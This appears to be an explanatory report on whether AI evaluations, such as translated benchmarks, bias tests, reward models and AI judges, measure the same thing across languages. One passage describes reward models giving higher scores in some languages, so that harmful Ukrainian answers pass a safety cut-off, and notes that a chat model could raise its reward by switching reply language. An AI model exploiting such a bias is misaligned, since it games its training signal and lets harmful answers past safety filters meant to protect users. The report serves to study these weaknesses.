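A ranking for Danish would need many more votes. With 10,000 votes, each of the 35 models would take part in about 570 comparisons. In LMArena's French ranking, models with roughly that many votes have a margin of error of ±26 to 30 points, more than half the gap between first and 18th place on compar:IA. So 10,000 votes would be enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but probably not to show whether Danes put Mistral first.

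If all four countries used the same screens, voting procedure, formula and model versions, differences in their results would be less likely to come from the site. Researchers could then compare what people ask in each country, how long they keep talking and whether they favour longer answers. They could also check how the same two models perform on similar questions in Danish and French.

As in Community Alignment, language and country would still be hard to separate. Recruitment could also distort comparisons between countries. If Danish libraries introduced the site to pensioners while French schools introduced it to pupils, a difference between the rankings might reflect age more than nationality. Termignon and colleagues are considering optional questions about broad user categories and experience with AI. If those categories included age, researchers could at least compare Danish pupils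 with French ones.

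## Whether translated tests and AI judges measure the same thing in every language

Even with the same website and formula, results from France and Denmark would be comparable only if the questions worked the same way in both languages. Suppose an arithmetic test for American children asks how many cents three quarters and a dime are worth, and a translator who doesn't know the coins translates "three quarters" into Turkish as the fraction. Turkish children who are just as good at arithmetic would get the question wrong. If two of the test's ten questions had faults like this, their average could fall by 20 percentage points.

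A translated test lacks measurement invariance when people or models of equal ability get different scores in different languages. Nobody can then tell whether a score gap between languages comes from the test or from those taking it.

Many tests of chat models are translations from English. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) checked whether the questions in two of these tests are equally difficult in every language studied. They gave about 100 open models 250 maths problems in 11 languages and 400 general knowledge questions in seven. Their basic formula for the chance of a correct answer is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty replacing the scores of two responses.

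Some languages are harder for models overall, so the researchers first aligned each language's scale with the English one, using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty varied least. They then tested the remaining questions for differences in difficulty. On average, 48.3% of these maths problems and 31.8% of these knowledge questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. In Swahili, the shares were 63% and 69%. The average shift was large enough to change a model's chance of answering correctly by about 22 percentage points.

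A question's difficulty can shift between languages even when the translation is good. Models may have read plenty of Swahili about farming and very little about anatomy, for example, which would make the anatomy questions harder. Model rankings were more stable across languages than the difficulty of individual questions. Dhar and colleagues picked half of the maths problems based on their difficulty in one language, and that half ranked models in another language almost exactly as the full test did (a correlation of 0.95). For the knowledge questions, the correlation was 0.88. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

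### Why a lower stereotype score need not mean a fairer model

Problems like these are harder to spot in a bias test, because its questions have no correct answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) audited ten open models with 362 English items, most of them from two widely used tests, StereoSet and BBQ. One item describes a nurse finishing a night shift. The model assigns a probability to "She was exhausted from caring for patients all night" and to the same sentence with "He". A score of 0.5 means the model has no preference, and a higher score means it leans towards the stereotype.

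Google Translate produced versions of the English items in seven other languages. As a control, Kumar also reworded the items in English, mainly by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. Rewording alone can change bias scores, so the control shows how much change to expect when the language stays the same.

| Version | Average score | Items on which the stereotype wins | Same choice as the English original |
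|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 0.536 | 63% | – |
| English reworded | – | – | 70% |
| Spanish | 0.528 | 57% | 63% |
| French | 0.519 | 57% | 62% |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 54% | 58% |
| Arabic | 0.516 | 56% | 59% |
| Korean | 0.510 | 54% | 56% |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 54% | 57% |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 51% | 54% |

Every model scored lower in every other language than in English. In Hindi, Korean and Swahili, the drop was clearly larger than rewording would produce. It was borderline in Arabic, Chinese and French, and in Spanish it could not be distinguished from the effect of rewording. An auditor who saw only the averages might conclude that these models are fairer in Hindi than in English.

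The individual items don't support that conclusion. Among the items on which a model leaned towards the stereotype in English, translation reversed the leaning in 23% and made it roughly neutral in 32%, compared with 15% and 16% for rewording. Among the items on which a model leaned against the stereotype in English, it leaned towards it in 29% after translation.

Preferences can therefore stay just as strong while the average falls. Suppose a model scores 0.7 on six items and 0.3 on four, for an average of 0.54. If one of the six flips to 0.3 after translation, the average drops to 0.50, a perfect result, although the model still has a clear preference on all ten items. The audit found a similar pattern, with scores typically 0.12 from neutral in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 from neutral in most other languages.

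Some translations destroyed the contrast that an item was testing. "He" and "she" are the same word in Swahili, so the two sentences about the nurse can become identical. Kumar removed 37 such cases. In other translations, the name "Ebony" became the word for a kind of wood, and "dumb" became the Hindi word for "mute". But these errors explain little of the drop. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 69% of the translations fully preserved the contrast, and the scores on those alone fell almost as far.

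Random noise isn't a good explanation either, at least in Hindi and Spanish. When another model reworded some of the translated items within the same language, the old and new scores correlated at 0.84 and 0.82. The correlation between English originals and translations was only 0.23. But the rewordings kept the crucial words, which translation has to change.

Kumar could not separate the two remaining explanations. The models may associate different things with the same groups in different languages, or a faithful translation may no longer express a stereotype that local people would recognise. No native speaker reviewed the translations. The comparison also excludes prejudices that the English tests leave out, such as those about caste. Kumar wrote 21 items on caste, tribal affiliation and labour migration, but could not compare them across languages because they have no English originals.

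### Do reward models keep their verdicts after translation?

Developers also use translated tests to check the reward models that supply a training signal in many languages. The largest early test was *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024). It contains about 2,870 pairs of responses from the English RewardBench, translated with Google Translate into 23 languages (counting Chinese in its two scripts as two). The researchers then removed items that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon".

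The tests covered both trained reward models and chat models prompted to act as AI judges. The table shows how often four of these models picked the response that RewardBench lists as better. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Type | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AI judge | 75.5% | 73.2% (Korean) | 77.6% (French) |
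| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | Reward model | 66.9% | 56.3% (Hindi) | 75.2% (Portuguese) |

AI judges scored an average of 3% lower in other languages than in English, while trained reward models scored more than 8% lower. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 6 points on chat and safety questions but only 2.3 points on reasoning, where answers are easier to verify. These models are now old. Part of the drop also came from the translations, since replacing a weaker translation system with Google Translate raised scores by 1% to 3%.

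A model could score 75% in both English and Indonesian but get different questions wrong in each. Gureja and colleagues therefore also measured how often each model preferred the same response in English and in translation. No model was fully consistent, and the more accurate models were not always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B but changed its verdicts between languages more often.

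The "correct" answers all come from the English test, so the researchers asked native speakers to judge a sample. The speakers initially agreed with the English verdicts 84.1% of the time in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. After the researchers filtered and refined the data, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. Most of the disagreements were about safety, where the speakers had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated this preference as a mistake and settled the labels after talking to the speakers. The higher agreement is therefore partly due to speakers accepting the test's rules once someone had explained them, rather than making the same choices on their own.

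### Higher scores for the same answer in Hindi

In M-RewardBench, a model picks the better of two answers in the same language. Developers also use the score of a single answer, for example to block any answer that scores below a fixed cut-off. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI judges and four reward models score an answer the same in each of 23 languages, including English.

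The AI judges and reward models did not score all languages alike. On a scale of 1 to 5, the AI judges gave an average of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models also tended to score Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic high and English, French and Spanish low. They generally gave higher scores to languages with less web text (a correlation of −0.81 between the amount of web text and the score).

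If a reward model added five points to every answer in Ukrainian and a developer blocked anything that scored below 2, ordinary accuracy tests would miss the bias.

| Answer | Score in English | Score in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful | −1 | 4 |

The reward model ranks the answers in the same order in both languages, so it would get 100% on a test of paired answers in either one. But the filter blocks the harmful answer in English and lets it through in Ukrainian. Comparisons between the languages also fail, because the harmful Ukrainian answer outscores the acceptable English one by a point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that means people would prefer the harmful answer 73% of the time, compared with 2% without the bonus.

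Ordinary training wouldn't remove such a bonus, because raters nearly always compare answers in the same language, so both answers receive the bonus and it cancels out. But a chat model that can choose which language to reply in could get a higher reward by switching languages.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar real case. On safety prompts, one reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. Yet a single cut-off, set to accept half of the answers across all languages, accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a loaded question about free speech, the same bad answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. Two newer AI judges showed the same pattern, with gaps of 14 to 33 points between the most and least accepted languages.

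The cause is unclear. Reward models gave higher scores in languages whose text was harder for them to predict, so uncertainty may raise their scores. But within a single language, chat answers that were harder to predict mostly scored lower, which doesn't fit that explanation.

Alternatively, the evaluators may detect fewer faults in languages they handle less well. Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answer from each pair, so a model that failed to detect the faults in a Hindi answer would appear to favour Hindi. The same reward model's accuracy on chat pairs was 99% in English and 83% in Hindi, which supports this explanation. Scoring the better answers too would help distinguish the two explanations, because a constant bonus for Hindi would raise both scores equally, while undetected faults would mainly raise the score of the worse answer.

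The answers may also differ more across languages than the study assumes. It describes M-RewardBench as professionally translated, but Google Translate produced the translations and people checked them afterwards.

Subtracting each language's average bonus reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9%, but it can't remove the whole gap because the bonus varies between answers. To apply the correction, the developer must also know which language an answer is in. When the researchers put Hindi content inside English sentences, a standard language detector labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English, and the share of answers above the cut-off rose from 50% to 75%.

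### Picking the answer that fits the culture

Accuracy on translated general questions is a poor guide to how a reward model handles cultural ones. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a separate test called CARB. Its 8,576 prompts cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures, each represented by one language. The reward model must pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

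The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, ranging from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. The best of the trained reward models averaged 73.0%. Safety was the easiest subject and values the hardest.

The researchers then used 17 reward models to train copies of the same chat model and tested each copy on cultural questions. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while their M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. A developer choosing a reward model for Thai or Arabic users would therefore learn more from a cultural test than from a translated general one.

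They also checked which changes to an answer affected the reward models' scores. Suppose an answer about gifts in China warns against giving a clock. Replacing "clock" with "fruit" makes the advice wrong, while deleting the words "in Chinese culture" leaves it intact. The best models' scores changed most when the substance changed. Weaker models' scores changed more with a missing cultural label, a rephrased sentence or a change of language, so a chat model trained on those scores could learn to mention a culture often without describing it accurately.

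CARB has some of the weaknesses of the tests it was designed to improve on. Language models wrote all the answers. They wrote the wrong ones from information about a mismatched culture, so the task is often to notice that an answer describes the wrong place, which is easier than choosing between two pieces of advice that are both plausible in Cairo. GPT-4o translated many of the prompts from English, including the questions about values. Three people checked 200 sets of answers for each culture and agreed more than 80% of the time.

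### When "praise" is not praise in German

Some researchers count particular kinds of behaviour instead of giving a model a score, and their categories may not carry over to another language either. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models respond when a prompt contains a false claim, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts a student or professor asked for reading material about the claim, and in others the user asked whether it was true.

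The researchers labelled phrases in the models' replies as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation. To check the scheme, two native speakers of each language labelled 200 lines of responses. For languages other than English, they started from the lead annotator's labels for an English translation, and could add, remove or change labels.

Some of these labels fit the English translation but not the original text. In the English translation, words such as "vivid" and "practical" looked like praise for the user's statement. Both German speakers rejected that label for the original words, "bildhafte" and "praxisnah". If the team had worked only from translations, it would have counted more flattery in German than German speakers saw.

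Agreement between the two speakers, where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 in German, 0.82 in English and between 0.87 and 0.89 in the other three languages. The shared starting labels probably raised the figures outside English, because two people who leave the same suggestion unchanged count as agreeing. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which labelled the full dataset, agreed less with the native speakers, scoring from 0.67 in Yoruba to 0.78 in English.

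When people asked for reading material, the models pushed back against the false claim in 65.3% of responses. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the responses that pushed back did so only indirectly. For five of the seven models, Hindi responses also contained the most praise. The researchers suggest that the indirectness fits cultures where people tend to communicate more implicitly. The praise in Hindi surprised them, because earlier research describes compliments as more restrained in South Asia. The models' Hindi may differ from how Hindi speakers write, or Gemini may apply the label "praise" too broadly in Hindi. Native speakers could test the second possibility by labelling a new sample from scratch.

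### When should an answer change with the language?

So far, a change in a model's output between languages has usually been a sign of trouble, but sometimes it is useful. If someone asks in Korean for the emergency number and gives no location, the Korean number is a sensible guess. That number is wrong if she has already said she lives in Mexico, whatever language she asks in.

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, studied cases in which the user's identity stays the same but the language changes. In their example, a model that knows the user is British answers a question about literature with Shakespeare when asked in English and with Cervantes when asked in Spanish.

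Three models answered 391 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian. The table shows how closely each model's answers agreed across the eight languages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The second column averages the results for users of eight nationalities.

| Model | No nationality given | Nationality given | Nationality given, after extra training |
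|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

A model that knows nothing about the user may reasonably use the language as a clue, so the first column isn't evidence of failure. The second column is more worrying because telling the models the user's nationality barely made their answers more consistent, which means the language of the question still strongly influenced them. When no nationality was stated, answers were also less consistent among the five languages with less web text than among English, Chinese and Spanish.

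The extra training used DPO. For each question, the preferred answer was the one the model had chosen in the most languages. No person judged the answers, and nothing in the method's design favours English.

However, a model can be consistent and still ignore what the user said, for example by giving a user who says she is Mexican the typical American answer in all eight languages. Rewarding the most common answer could reinforce that kind of mistake, so Resck and colleagues separately measured whether models followed the stated nationality. They report that the training largely preserved this behavior. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores may not apply to current products.

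### Checks before comparing languages

Native speakers can catch a lost contrast or a wrong label before it affects the scores, but they need to work from the original text. They should also record their own judgments before seeing the English answer. Otherwise, high agreement may only mean that they found the suggested answer acceptable.

A rewording control measures how much a score changes when items are reworded in the same language, but it needs enough items. With about 360 items per language, Kumar's test detected a shift of 0.04 in 70% of simulations and a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. Detecting the smaller shift reliably would take about 850 items. Several differences between languages in the audit were around 0.02, so many published comparisons that use short tests may have too few items to be interpretable.

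Locally written items can cover subjects that no translation would include. Kumar cites KoBBQ, a Korean version of BBQ, whose developers found that many of the original items did not work in Korean as written. But locally written items have no exact English counterparts, so researchers cannot use them to compare languages directly. The same is true of locally written dialogues. Using both translated and locally written items would let researchers measure changes between languages with the first and look for local problems with the second.

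Human ratings in each language are the main check on AI judges, because a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an AI judge marked passages in AI-generated stories from five African communities and sorted them into categories. Across three runs, its categories matched 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the language. But even on the most lenient measure, its agreement with human annotations was only 0.46 out of 1 in Hausa and 0.41 in Xhosa. The human annotators disagreed with each other more than the judge's runs did, so part of the mismatch comes from differences between people.

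AI judges often fail to repeat a verdict when the language changes. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites an experiment by Fu and Liu that tested five AI judges in 25 languages. Agreement across languages averaged only about 0.3 and was lower in languages with little data. Training a judge for multilingual use did not solve the problem.

Agreement also depends on the type of judgment. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which agreement between people and an AI judge was 0.49 for choosing between two answers and 0.31 for scoring a single answer. Agreement was significantly lower in Bengali and Odia. Other studies in the review did not compare the judge with people. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges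 agreed with each other fairly well on whether a reply to a violent request was a refusal, but poorly on whether a reply was culturally sensitive. A developer who can collect only a few hundred human ratings per language should therefore use most of them for cultural questions, where a second AI judge is least able to replace them.
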